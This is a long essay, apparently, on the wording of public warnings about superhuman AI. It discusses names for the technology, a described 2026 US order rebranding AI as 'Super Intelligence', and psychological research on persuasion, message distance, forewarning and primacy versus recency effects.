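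In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to include systems that could do this while lacking many human abilities. The term is therefore broader than "superintelligence" in one respect, because it would cover software that transformed factories and laboratories but could not hold a conversation. Someone who adopts it to sound more moderate also changes which systems they are talking about.

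Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considered his audience when choosing a name. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he preferred "powerful AI" to "AGI" because he found the older term imprecise and associated with science fiction and hype. He also thought people took claims about radical futures less seriously when speakers made them in a science-fiction tone. This is close to the trigger claim, but he offered it as an observation and cited no test.

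Amodei changed the name to "powerful AI" but kept his claim just as large. He described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and imagined millions of copies of it working together like a country of geniuses. An experiment would have to show whether a modest name makes this extraordinary idea easier to accept. Few of the people who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement gave science fiction as a reason, but that statement used neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence".

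More recently, by contrast, a participant in an online discussion among people who study AI risk suggested "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that far outstrips humanity as a whole. Others had begun to use "superintelligence" for systems that were very good at some coding tasks and poor at much else. The proposer thought it was futile to defend a simple, attractive word against such uses, and preferred a clumsy one that nobody would want to apply to anything else.

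Some participants disagreed. One saw no reason to give up a word with an established definition so quickly. Another suggested "takeover-capable AI" because a system might seize power without being vastly more intelligent than people, as some human rulers have done. A third objected that the proposal failed to distinguish AI that nobody could control from AI that could build such a system, although the two need different safeguards. The participants were mainly choosing words to use among themselves, so the name that suits them may work badly in a radio interview.

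### How the US government came to say "Super Intelligence"

On 19 September 2026, Donald Trump told his Truth Social followers that "artificial intelligence" was an inaccurate term and asked them to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) reports that "Supreme Intelligence" angered some of his religious supporters, who replied that only God is the supreme intelligence.

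Trump withdrew the name the next day. He wrote that it was losing badly, "probably because of its relationship to the Supreme Court", and began a new vote between the other two. The protesters had objected to what the name implied about God, and were not necessarily hostile to the technology. Trump's explanation for the name's failure differed from his critics' explanation, which suggests how easily a speaker can misjudge why people dislike a word.

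At the United Nations General Assembly later that month, Trump proposed the eventual name, "super intelligence", which was not among the three. He complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order that followed mentions no other consultation. The voters were Trump's online followers choosing the name they liked better, so their votes do not show whether the name would change anyone's opinion of AI.

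Trump signed the order on 29 September, after a summit with technology executives described in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in federal agencies' letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

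The order gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, the existing definition of AI applies. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

The White House justified the new name by pointing to how much AI can do. According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The order contains a similar argument about "today's frontier systems", the most advanced ones. But the name also covers simple software that no one would call frontier.

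Agencies took time to switch terms. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the order, records that on 2 October AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". In early December Giella still found both terms on State Department and Department of Energy pages.

Private companies are not required to use the new term, but on 8 October Trump warned that the White House would regard anyone who refused as an "ENEMY". Elon Musk adopted the term enthusiastically, and Meta used it in messages. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an industry lobbyist predicted that companies would use it when they had to, for example with the administration. Its spread among companies is therefore poor evidence that they find it persuasive.

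The same article quotes two academics who doubted the plan. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, called it wishful thinking to expect a misleading new name to reverse public hostility to AI and data centres. He argued that if "artificial" already frightened people, "super" was far more worrying. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, noted that the phrase implies going beyond human intelligence, not just simulating it.

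Neither had measured the public's reaction to the new name, and such a measurement would be hard to interpret. In a Quinnipiac poll, 25% of voters were satisfied with Trump's approach to AI and 58% were dissatisfied, so some Americans will hear "super intelligence" mainly as his phrase. A change in support after the order might reflect opinions of the president more than of the word.

The history of the name "artificial intelligence" suggests that a disputed term can become accepted. The organisers of a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College chose it to bring mathematicians, psychologists and engineers together under an abstract heading. Many scientists never liked it. In 1969 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, thought the name would last and that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". People kept using it, and most probably no longer think about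 what "artificial" means when they hear "AI". The word "super" could lose its effect on listeners in the same way.

### Warnings about superintelligence after the order

On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". Under the order's definition, this is support for a technology that includes spam filters and medical software. Someone who knows only the older meaning could think he supports machines that outdo people at everything. A month later Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A listener used to the government's definition may wrongly think he wants to ban chatbots.

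In print, spelling helps a little to tell the two meanings apart. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. Radio listeners can't hear the difference, and a newspaper headline may not preserve it. Trump moved between the meanings on 4 December, when he praised "super intelligence" as a more accurate name for AI, then added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful with that.

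The new usage could make listeners less likely to dismiss a warning. In Langer and colleagues' first experiment, familiarity varied more with the name than any other property did, and they cite earlier research that links familiarity with acceptance of a system. If schools, agencies and companies all talk about super intelligence, the word may stop sounding like science fiction. But an office worker who has used "SI" all week to tidy up her emails may think of that tool when she hears the warning, and find it hard to believe that SI could end human control of the future.

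Speakers can reduce misunderstanding by saying what the name means when they use it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did this when he warned about "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". His sentence remains clear whatever the government calls its software, but a slogan such as "ban superintelligence" depends entirely on the listener's understanding of the word. A definition only helps people who are still listening, so a speaker who fears that the name will put them off might give the description first.

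The order has also made the missing experiment harder in the United States. Researchers who test "superintelligence" there now will be measuring reactions to a word the president has promoted for more than two months, with no earlier experiment for comparison. They could run the same test in Britain or another English-speaking country where the government still says "AI". A difference between the countries would not prove that the order caused it, but similar results would suggest that the reaction does not depend on Trump.

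## Why would a listener reject a message in its first sentence?

Whatever a speaker calls superhuman AI, a listener may object to the claim itself, resent the attempt to persuade them, or distrust the speaker. Psychologists have good evidence that messages on other subjects are less persuasive when their claims are far from what the audience already believes, or when the audience knows that someone is about to try to persuade them. There is much weaker support for the popular explanation that people shut out reminders of death. No published experiment appears to have isolated any of these mechanisms in a message about superhuman AI, so the case that they apply there is mainly an inference from other research.

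### Claims far from what the listener believes

In social judgement theory, a person's attitude to an issue is a set of ranges instead of a single point. Sherif, Kelly and colleagues describe three ranges in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*. The latitude of acceptance contains the position a person likes best and any others they would accept. The latitude of rejection contains the positions they find objectionable, and the latitude of noncommitment contains those they neither accept nor reject. A message in a person's latitude of rejection should change their mind little or not at all.

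People reject more positions when an issue matters to their sense of who they are. In one study, 20 Indian students in the United States sorted 50 statements about India, from very favourable to very unfavourable. Ten were committed nationalists, and ten took no part in Indian affairs, though they also thought well of their country. The nationalists rejected about 30 statements on average, compared with about 15 for the others, and were undecided about 4, compared with 13.

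People with moderate opinions on an issue can still reject many positions on it. During a 1966 Senate campaign in Texas, politically active people who were undecided or lukewarm about the candidates rejected nearly as many positions as people with extreme views did. So a software engineer with no firm opinion on superintelligence might still reject most claims about it, because AI is her profession. Someone who has never thought about the subject probably has a wide latitude of noncommitment and more room to change their mind.

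In the best-known test of distance, Bochner and Insko (1966) gave people messages that recommended anything from eight hours of sleep a night down to none, as described in Nemecek (1985), *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*. When the source was moderately credible, more extreme advice changed opinions more up to a point, then less. When the source was highly credible, opinion change rose steadily until the most extreme advice, where it dropped sharply, though the drop was not statistically significant.

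Distance and surprise are easy to confuse in such experiments because listeners usually expect a speaker to hold a fairly normal view. Advice to give up sleep, for example, is both far from their own opinion and unexpected. In a study of 183 students at a small college, Nemecek tried to separate the two by varying who spoke about college rules and what they proposed. Distance still had an effect when he held surprise constant.

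Researchers have expressed the idea as a formula:

**change in belief = weight × (message position − listener's position)**

*The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change* (Huang, 2020) describes a 1983 model by Fink, Kaplowitz and Bauer in which listeners give a message less weight the further it is from what they already believe. If the weight were constant, a more extreme message would always move them further.

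Suppose a listener puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and a speaker puts it at 20%, 60% or 95%. All numbers in this example are illustrative, not experimental results. The listener's existing belief has a strength of 1. The message has a strength of e^(−distance/30), where distance is the gap between the two estimates in percentage points. This strength is close to 1 when the gap is small and falls by 63% with every 30 points. The message's weight is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

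| Speaker's figure | Distance in points | Strength of the message | Weight | Change in points | Listener's new figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 0.61 | 0.38 | +5.7 | 10.7% |
| 60% | 55 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +7.6 | 12.6% |
| 95% | 90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +4.3 | 9.3% |

The 60% claim moves this listener furthest. The 95% claim moves them less than the 20% claim does, but it still raises their estimate. In this model, an extreme message is weak but does not backfire, and Huang notes that there is little evidence that messages push people in the opposite direction.

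The weight falls more slowly for people who consider a wider range of positions. If this listener's range were twice as wide, the 95% claim would raise their estimate to about 21%. Hearing an extreme claim first may widen the range. Fink, Kaplowitz and Bauer expected a proposed 15% rise in tuition fees to seem less extreme to students who had first read a proposal for a 50% rise, and their results supported all but one of their hypotheses. If AI messages work the same way, a bold opening could make a later, more moderate claim easier to accept, the opposite of what campaigners who delay the bold claim expect.

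Huang also tested how 448 online participants responded to a message about the length of a prison sentence when its position was far from their own. The results best fitted a model in which people give a distant message less weight but don't misjudge what it recommends. However, a prison sentence in years leaves less room for misunderstanding than "Superintelligence could arrive", and Sherif and colleagues found that people who are more involved in an issue exaggerate how far a speaker's position is from their own.

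The evidence from AI messages is indirect. At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares found that people's initial estimates of the risk did not significantly predict who changed their answer. Distance could still have an effect, because a test for a simple trend could miss movement that first rises and then falls with distance, as in the table.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave each AI specialist one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. On average, the specialists became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. Field thinks they may have moved so little because they already had settled views of AI as either a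 controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Social judgement theory would predict little change in such highly involved people. But only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The distance between a claim and a listener's own view can explain why the claim persuades few people. This supports the idea that an extreme opening triggers rejection more than the idea that it blocks whatever follows. If a speaker opens with 95% and then admits that 20% is more realistic, the second figure is closer to the listener's view and should carry more weight, so distance alone gives the listener no reason to ignore it.

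### Early warning that persuasion is coming

An opening word can also reveal that the speaker is about to try to change the listener's mind. Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, give the example of a telephone seller whose overly friendly greeting puts people on guard before the pitch begins. Their 2003 meta-analysis pools the results of experiments in which researchers warned some participants that they were about to receive a message opposed to their views.

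Across 17 studies, participants who received a warning before a message agreed with the message less than those who received no warning, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. If half of the unwarned participants were above some level of agreement, about 35% of the warned ones would be.

This resistance seems to require thought, because the difference disappeared when researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message. The difference also depended on how much people had at stake. Several of the experiments varied this by telling students that a new university policy, such as compulsory final exams, would begin either at once or years later. Across six studies that varied involvement, the difference was 0.92 standard deviations for people with a lot at stake and almost zero for people with little.

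Forewarning is a poor explanation for a listener who is indifferent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away has little at stake, so the warning should barely affect them. Forewarning better explains a listener who argues back, such as a programmer who expects AI to threaten her job next year and starts preparing objections when she hears the word "superintelligence". Because she is listening closely, she will probably hear the caveat that experts disagree, and she may use it as an objection.

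Warnings had the opposite effect when researchers measured opinions before the message arrived. Across 20 studies, people shifted towards the position they were about to hear by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. They shifted most when they expected an expert, and hardly at all when they expected someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument change their view early to avoid seeming gullible. The shift was shallow, since it largely vanished when researchers told participants the message was cancelled. On subjects that affected them personally, people moved away from the message's position even before hearing it.

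In seven studies, researchers compared warned listeners with people who had received neither a warning nor a message. On average, the warned listeners ended up slightly closer to the message's position, although the estimate was uncertain. A warning may therefore reduce a message's effect without eliminating it.

It is unclear whether a single word at the start of a message works like these warnings. The experimenters usually told people that a message would try to persuade them, or which side it would take. "Superintelligence" reveals only the subject, and in three studies where participants learned only the subject in advance, their opinions hardly changed before the message. An opening such as "superintelligence could kill us all" also reveals the position. The audience at the Harvard talk knew from the book's title what Soares would argue, and on average they still moved towards his view,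 but nobody compared them with an audience that didn't know.

### Claims that sound like science fiction

Speakers often worry that mentioning superintelligence will remind listeners of *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* help audiences imagine losing control of AI. But they think the killer robots and charismatic heroes also make the danger seem like something from a story about supervillains.

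Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, has offered a more general explanation. People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they know. He suggests that they also reject claims that break a familiar pattern. The idea of water flowing uphill or a machine thinking strikes them as absurd, so they dismiss it without examining the reasons for it.

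A listener could reject a message in its first sentence because the opening claim seems too implausible to consider, much as people delete an email from a prince offering them a fortune without reading the terms. This would explain both what triggers the rejection and why it blocks the rest of the message.

Yudkowsky accepts that this shortcut usually works, because most objects do fall. It fails when someone knows a deeper rule that predicts an exception, like the physics that makes a helium balloon rise. More generally, it fails when people let a claim's strangeness outweigh strong but abstract evidence. He also thinks it fails for forecasts over decades, because technology changes the patterns people use to judge what is normal. He thinks people have so often been wrong to call predictions absurd over the last few centuries that they would have done better to say "I don't know".

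The track record of absurd-sounding predictions is hard to assess, because people remember the ones that came true and forget most of the others. A busy listener who dismisses every strange forecast will be right most of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* discusses when to stop thinking about a strange claim. It gives a clear example of stopping too early: a man hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and refuses to consider it further. The author calls it "a coward's way out" to rely on other people to correct such errors. Yet a listener who can't assess the technical argument about AI may have little besides other people's judgment to rely on.

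There is little direct evidence that this reaction makes people reject warnings about AI. Few people who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement called it science fiction, though some of Field's specialists made similar comments. One dismissed the text they had read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films, but both specialists were responding to more than an opening word.

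Films could also make warnings easier to believe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers who argued that fear of an AI takeover is a product of culture, because a century of stories about robot takeovers had taught people to see one as a logical progression. If they are right, a listener who thinks of *The Terminator* may find the warning more plausible.

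### Death, exponential growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail to engage the public.

The most dramatic reason Trippenbach and colleagues give is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They draw on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s to explain how people reminded of death protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and clinging to their culture's view of the world. They conclude that a phrase like "everyone dies" triggers these defences directly.

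A large attempt to reproduce one of the theory's central findings failed. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff describe a repeat of a 1994 experiment, run in 21 US laboratories with more than 2,200 people. Some participants reflected on their own deaths, and then everyone compared two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Thinking about death had increased people's preference for the patriotic writer in the original experiment, but it made almost no difference in the repeat. The estimated effect was 0.07 standard deviations, and the true effect could easily be zero.

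To address the objection that they lacked the necessary skill, the researchers had about half of the laboratories design their own version from the published description, while the others followed a procedure with detailed advice from several of the original authors. Neither group found the effect. The timing may have mattered, because the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. One of the original authors had said they would not run a study about patriotism at such a time. Klein and colleagues say that the effect may still be real, but that researchers now need a convincing demonstration of it.

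Later work has mostly added to the doubts. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalyzes the data under many sets of assumptions, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 Americans online.

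*Registered Replication Report*, a project with 3,447 people in 11 countries, supports a different part of the theory. It shows that researchers can bring thoughts of death to people's minds, especially if they test for them immediately. A warning about extinction could therefore make listeners think about death, but it remains in doubt whether they would then defend themselves by rejecting the warning.

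None of these experiments tested whether people dismiss a message because it mentions death. They undermine the theory behind the argument, but people might still avoid the subject for simpler reasons, such as not wanting to spoil an evening. The more direct evidence about AI also gives little reason to think people generally dismiss such messages, since headlines about extinction made participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe.

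Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples fit their explanation poorly. They report that news of teenage suicides linked to chatbots drew far more public interest than warnings of extinction, although both are about death. They also note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy, which they attribute to the many viewers who remembered the Second World War. So familiarity, rather than the absence of death, explains why some of these messages work.

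Their second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. If some measure of AI ability doubled every year, after ten years it would be 1,024 times its starting value. Someone who expected it to gain the same amount every year as it did in the first would predict only 11 times. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, feels unrealistic to many readers. Experiments since the 1970s have found this bias even in educated people who know about it.

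That bias could make "within ten years" sound impossible in an opening sentence. But people can understand exponential growth and still doubt that it will continue. One of Field's specialists complained that the text "extrapolate[s] naively from a graph", and pointed out that transistors cannot keep shrinking forever. Another compared the argument to old predictions that computers would become intelligent once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. These two specialists would want reasons to think that the trend will last and that it measures intelligence, which an explanation of doubling would not give them.

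The third reason is that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Few listeners can connect a story about swarms of tiny machines with their own lives, whereas any parent can imagine a child in trouble. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on the self-reference effect, which they define as a tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. People can forget a warning they believed, so the effect may help explain why they rank AI low among their concerns, but it is weak evidence that they reject the idea when they first hear it.

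### Suspicion that the speaker is selling something

In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was selling shares in a company, said that the human voice could be transmitted across the Atlantic before many years. His accusers called his statements absurd and charged him with fraud. Yudkowsky suspects that people object more strongly to a strange claim when it might be part of a swindle. If he is right, listeners will treat a forecast of superintelligence as harmless entertainment until they think the speaker wants investment, votes or donations.

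Psychologists distinguish two reasons why listeners discount what a speaker says. Nemecek describes them as a knowledge bias, when listeners think the speaker has a distorted view of the facts, and a reporting bias, when they think the speaker is unwilling to tell the truth. A listener might suspect an AI researcher of knowledge bias because everyone she meets at work believes in superintelligence, and suspect her employer of reporting bias because it needs investors.

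Speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a convicted mobster and a prosecutor each argued for giving law enforcement either more power or less. People found both men more credible when they argued for what would hurt them. When both argued for more power, the mobster was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. A later experiment used the same speech by a candidate for mayor and changed only what participants knew about his background and his audience. The speech persuaded more people when it contradicted what they expected him to say.

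This is hard to apply to AI because listeners disagree about what the speaker's interests are. When the head of an AI company says that its technology could end humanity, one listener may think he is risking lost sales and new regulation, and believe him more for it. Another may share Ball's and Marx's view that such talk makes the product look powerful, and take it as an advertisement. The statement could also be too surprising to be believed. Nemecek cites research in which people doubted that a speaker had said or meant something extremely out of character.

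Leaving the AI industry removes only some of a listener's suspicion about a speaker's motives. Geoffrey Hinton is hard to accuse of promoting Google's products because he has left the company. But one speaker in *Why They Disagree* said that prominent men in science talk about existential risk out of status anxiety, because they had often been the smartest people around and felt threatened by AI. A listener who believes this can discount a warning from almost any famous scientist, regardless of employer.

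Many people distrust AI companies. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 42% believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed they did. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report whether the distrustful people were more likely to reject warnings about superhuman AI. They may have been less likely to, because someone who thinks the companies are reckless has more reason to fear what they are building. Distrust may weaken a warning most when the warning comes from the companies themselves.

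## Does what comes first count for more?

People sometimes give more weight to what they hear first and sometimes to what they hear last. Which one depends on the timing, how much they think about the subject and how the speaker groups the material. These findings come from research on persuasion and on how people judge each other, and none of the experiments used a message about superhuman AI. Most of them compared two opposing messages that participants received in full, whereas the advice to mention superhuman AI late concerns the order of sentences within a single message, which people can stop listening to at any time.

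### How the law of primacy rose and fell

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a text arguing for one side of a controversial issue, then a text arguing for the other. The side they read first influenced them more. Lund called this the law of primacy in persuasion, and other researchers generally accepted it for 25 years. But in 1950 Cromwell reported that later arguments persuaded people more than earlier ones.

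Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University took up the conflict in their 1957 book *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, the first speaker had more influence in many of the studies, the last speaker had more in others, and order made no difference in some. These results ended the idea of a general law, and researchers began to look for particular conditions under which order might matter.

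Hovland's group suspected that commitment was one. People who have heard only one side often do something that commits them to it, such as telling a neighbour what they think. Later evidence on this is mixed. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), a review for trial lawyers, describes research in which mock jurors said partway through a trial which way they were leaning. The researchers expected this to make the early evidence more influential, but it did not, and what jurors learned last had more impact. A listener who mutters "science fiction" after the first sentence may therefore still be open to the rest. But jurors may be more open to later evidence than a dinner guest would be, because they know they are supposed to weigh both sides.

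### How moving a week's delay changes the winner

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could give the advantage to either the first message or the last. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a real damages case over a defective vaporiser, putting all the material supporting the plaintiff in one block and all the material supporting the defendant in another. Some participants received the plaintiff's block first and others the defendant's.

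Miller and Campbell also had some participants wait a week between the two sides, and some wait a week between the second side and their judgement. The side heard first had the advantage when the only delay came before the judgement. The side heard last had the advantage when the only delay came between the sides, as Changing Minds' *Recency effect* also reports. Order made little difference with no delay or with both delays.

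They explain this by assuming that people forget a message quickly at first and then more slowly, and that the first message people hear keeps a small advantage over a later one when the same amount of time has passed since hearing each.

Suppose a message has a strength of 100 when it ends, 90 an hour later, 50 after a week and 40 after two weeks. Each side takes an hour to present, and the side that presents first gets 10 extra points. These numbers are illustrative, not Miller and Campbell's measurements.

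| Delay | Strength of the first side | Strength of the second side | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 + 10 = 100 | 100 | Neither |
| A week before the judgement | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 | First, by 10 |
| A week between the sides | 50 + 10 = 60 | 100 | Second, by 40 |
| A week at both points | 40 + 10 = 50 | 50 | Neither |

Participants in the two middle rows hear the same words and wait the same total time. Moving the week-long wait from the end to the middle changes a 10-point lead for the first side into a 40-point lead for the second. In the last row, participants hear the first side a week before the second, but by the time they respond they are forgetting slowly, so the first side loses only 10 points from the age difference, and its early advantage offsets that loss.

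For example, suppose a campaigner warns a student society about superintelligence and a critic replies. If the critic speaks a week later and the students vote straight afterwards, the critic should benefit. If both speak on the same evening and the students vote a week later, the campaigner should benefit. The account predicts much less about a four-sentence message, because the listener hears all four sentences at almost the same time.

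Other trial experiments have not always fitted this pattern. In one, 160 undergraduates read excerpts from a jury trial, and the side they read last had more influence. Inserting material from another trial, either between the two sides or before the judgement, did not change this, perhaps because the material was too short for people to forget much. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier research had not simulated courtroom procedure properly. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of witnesses and testimony, and found a primacy effect.

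### Why the first message matters more to careful listeners

Elaboration, which is how much a listener thinks about the content of a message, helps explain some of the conflicting results. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, reported two experiments that varied the order of opposing messages and the topic's personal relevance to participants. The first message had more influence on participants' final judgement when the situation made them think hard, and the second had more when it did not.

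A likely reason is that people who think hard about the first message form a firm opinion, which they can use to find faults in the second. People who barely think about the first message have little to defend, and the second is fresher in their minds.

Two earlier experiments compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) gave both groups a message that persuaded them equally, followed by a weak opposing message. The weak message changed the opinions of those who don't enjoy thinking hard, while the others kept their new view. Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) played mock jurors an ambiguous confession, and each side then explained why it fitted its case. Jurors who enjoyed thinking hard tended to accept the explanation from the side that presented the confession and spoke first. The others tended to agree with the side that spoke second.

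Knowledge of the topic may have a similar effect. In 1961 Robert Lana gave some people a long introductory talk on an unfamiliar topic and gave others a short talk or none. Twelve days later, they all heard arguments for and against. People who had heard the long talk tended to agree with the side that came first, while those who had heard no talk tended to agree with the side that came last.

These results suggest that the opening matters most to people who care about AI and think about it, such as a programmer worried about her job. Someone who half-listens to the whole message should be influenced more by how it ends, so the results don't fit well with the idea that a bold opening spoils the rest of a message for inattentive listeners. The main danger of a bold opening for them is that they stop listening.

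The layout of the material can reverse the pattern. Petty, Tormala and colleagues (2001) asked participants to read arguments for and against a proposed exam policy, which were grouped into labelled blocks for only some of them. With blocks, people who were more motivated to think were more susceptible to primacy than the less motivated, as Haugtvedt and Wegener would predict. Without blocks, the more motivated people were more susceptible to recency. Perhaps a careful reader forms an opinion at the end of a labelled block, but keeps revising it while reading a mixture.

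If the same applies to speeches about AI, careful listeners may make up their minds before hearing the doubts when a speaker spends half an hour on the danger and then a separate five-minute block on "what we don't know". They would have less reason to decide early if the speaker mentioned each doubt beside the claim it limits.

How often people give their opinion may matter too. In 1992 Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that people who update their judgement after each piece of information would give more weight to the latest piece, while people who judge only at the end would give more weight to the first. Smith and colleagues (2009) showed people videos of a frisbee player's skills, ordered from best to worst or from worst to best. Most groups gave higher ratings to the player who started well, but order did not affect a group that rated the player after each skill. Dial tests, in which people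 turn a dial to record their approval while a message plays, could therefore make an opening seem less important than it is to someone who simply listens.

### When first words change the meaning of later ones

The classic evidence that early words colour later ones comes from a study of how people judge each other, *Forming Impressions of Personality* (Asch, 1946). Asch told one group of students that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same list in reverse order.

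Most people who heard "intelligent" first imagined an able person with some faults. Those who heard "envious" first tended to imagine someone whose problems got in the way of their abilities. Asch noticed that some words in the middle of the list changed meaning depending on the order. For example, "critical" could sound like a strength in an intelligent person and a defect in an envious one.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives two reasons for the primacy effect. One is this colouring, and the other is that people pay more attention to what comes first. A person who rejects "superintelligence" and then hears "experts disagree" as a retreat is letting the earlier words colour the later ones, much as Asch's students did with "critical".

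FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, which tracks attempts to repeat Asch's research, lists two mixed results and one failure. The failure is less damaging to the order effect than it looks, because Nauts and colleagues (2014) tested a different idea that people trace to Asch's paper, that a person's warmth dominates the impression they make. *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) did test order, by comparing reactions to someone described as "fun, witty, and vicious" or "vicious, witty, and fun". The description that started with "fun" drew more favorable reactions, but the effect was small.

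*Matters Order* (2019) reports a larger effect. Across three experiments with nearly 900 participants, the primacy effect was strong, even on indirect tests designed to capture automatic reactions. By contrast, in *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), people judged others from their actual behaviour in a series of situations, and their overall impressions were more closely related to their judgements of the later situations.

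These results may differ because a vague adjective such as "critical" can take its meaning from the words around it, while each new behaviour gives an observer something more definite to judge. The sentence "Superintelligence could arrive" is more like the adjectives, since few listeners can compare it with anything they have seen. But the adjectives described a person, and none of these studies shows that the effect also occurs with statements about a technology.

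### Strongest argument first or last

A speaker with several arguments for the same conclusion can start with the strongest or build up to it. According to the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, quoted in LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Message*, building up might help slightly on average, but the benefit is "likely so small as to be negligible". Dropping weak arguments may help more than reordering them. *The paradox of argument strength* reports that weak arguments undermine strong ones in the same message.

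Order can have a larger effect when listeners use it to guess what the speaker considers important, as Igou and Bless proposed in *Inferring the importance of arguments*. People expect the most important argument at the start of a one-sided message but at the end of a two-sided one, according to *Sequential information processing in persuasion* (Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2022). In *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007), Igou and Bless found no reliable order effect when they gave participants a reason to drop this expectation, such as saying that the arguments were in random order. Sullivan found no evidence for a similar explanation of the trait lists, so this kind of explanation may apply to arguments but not to descriptions of people.

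Opening with Go could be a problem, because a listener who expects the best argument first may conclude that a board game is the best evidence the speaker has. Researchers used a game called the Stick Contest to study how weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less when they expect a speaker to show the strongest evidence available. The speaker could reduce this risk by saying at once that Go is only a familiar example.

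An opening can also give listeners a reason to accept what follows. Linne and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned that a restaurant used only fresh ingredients, and then that it had a small menu. They viewed the small menu more favourably than they otherwise would have, because people associate small menus with fresh food. When participants instead learned that the restaurant had no outdoor seating, the fresh ingredients gave them no reason to view that more favourably. The story about Go can help in this way only if listeners believe that progress in a game is evidence about progress elsewhere.

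Linne and colleagues' own experiment tested order more directly. They gave 206 people, mostly students, four arguments about abolishing cash, then measured their attitudes on a seven-point scale. Some participants read an argument against abolition first, then three others that ranged from strongly in favour to neutral. Their average support was 4.43 when the argument most in favour came right after the opposing one, and 3.83 when it came last.

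Linne and colleagues therefore advise speakers to put a strong argument directly after one from the other side. For AI, this would mean giving a good reason for doubt and then the best reason for concern. The evidence for this advice is weak. When the opening argument favoured abolition and the strong argument opposed it, the same change of order made a difference of only 0.12 points. The pattern they predicted explained about 2% of the variation in attitudes, and with about 26 people in each group, the gaps between individual groups are uncertain. The opening arguments also never appeared in any other position, so their content might explain the results.

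### Starting with what the audience already believes

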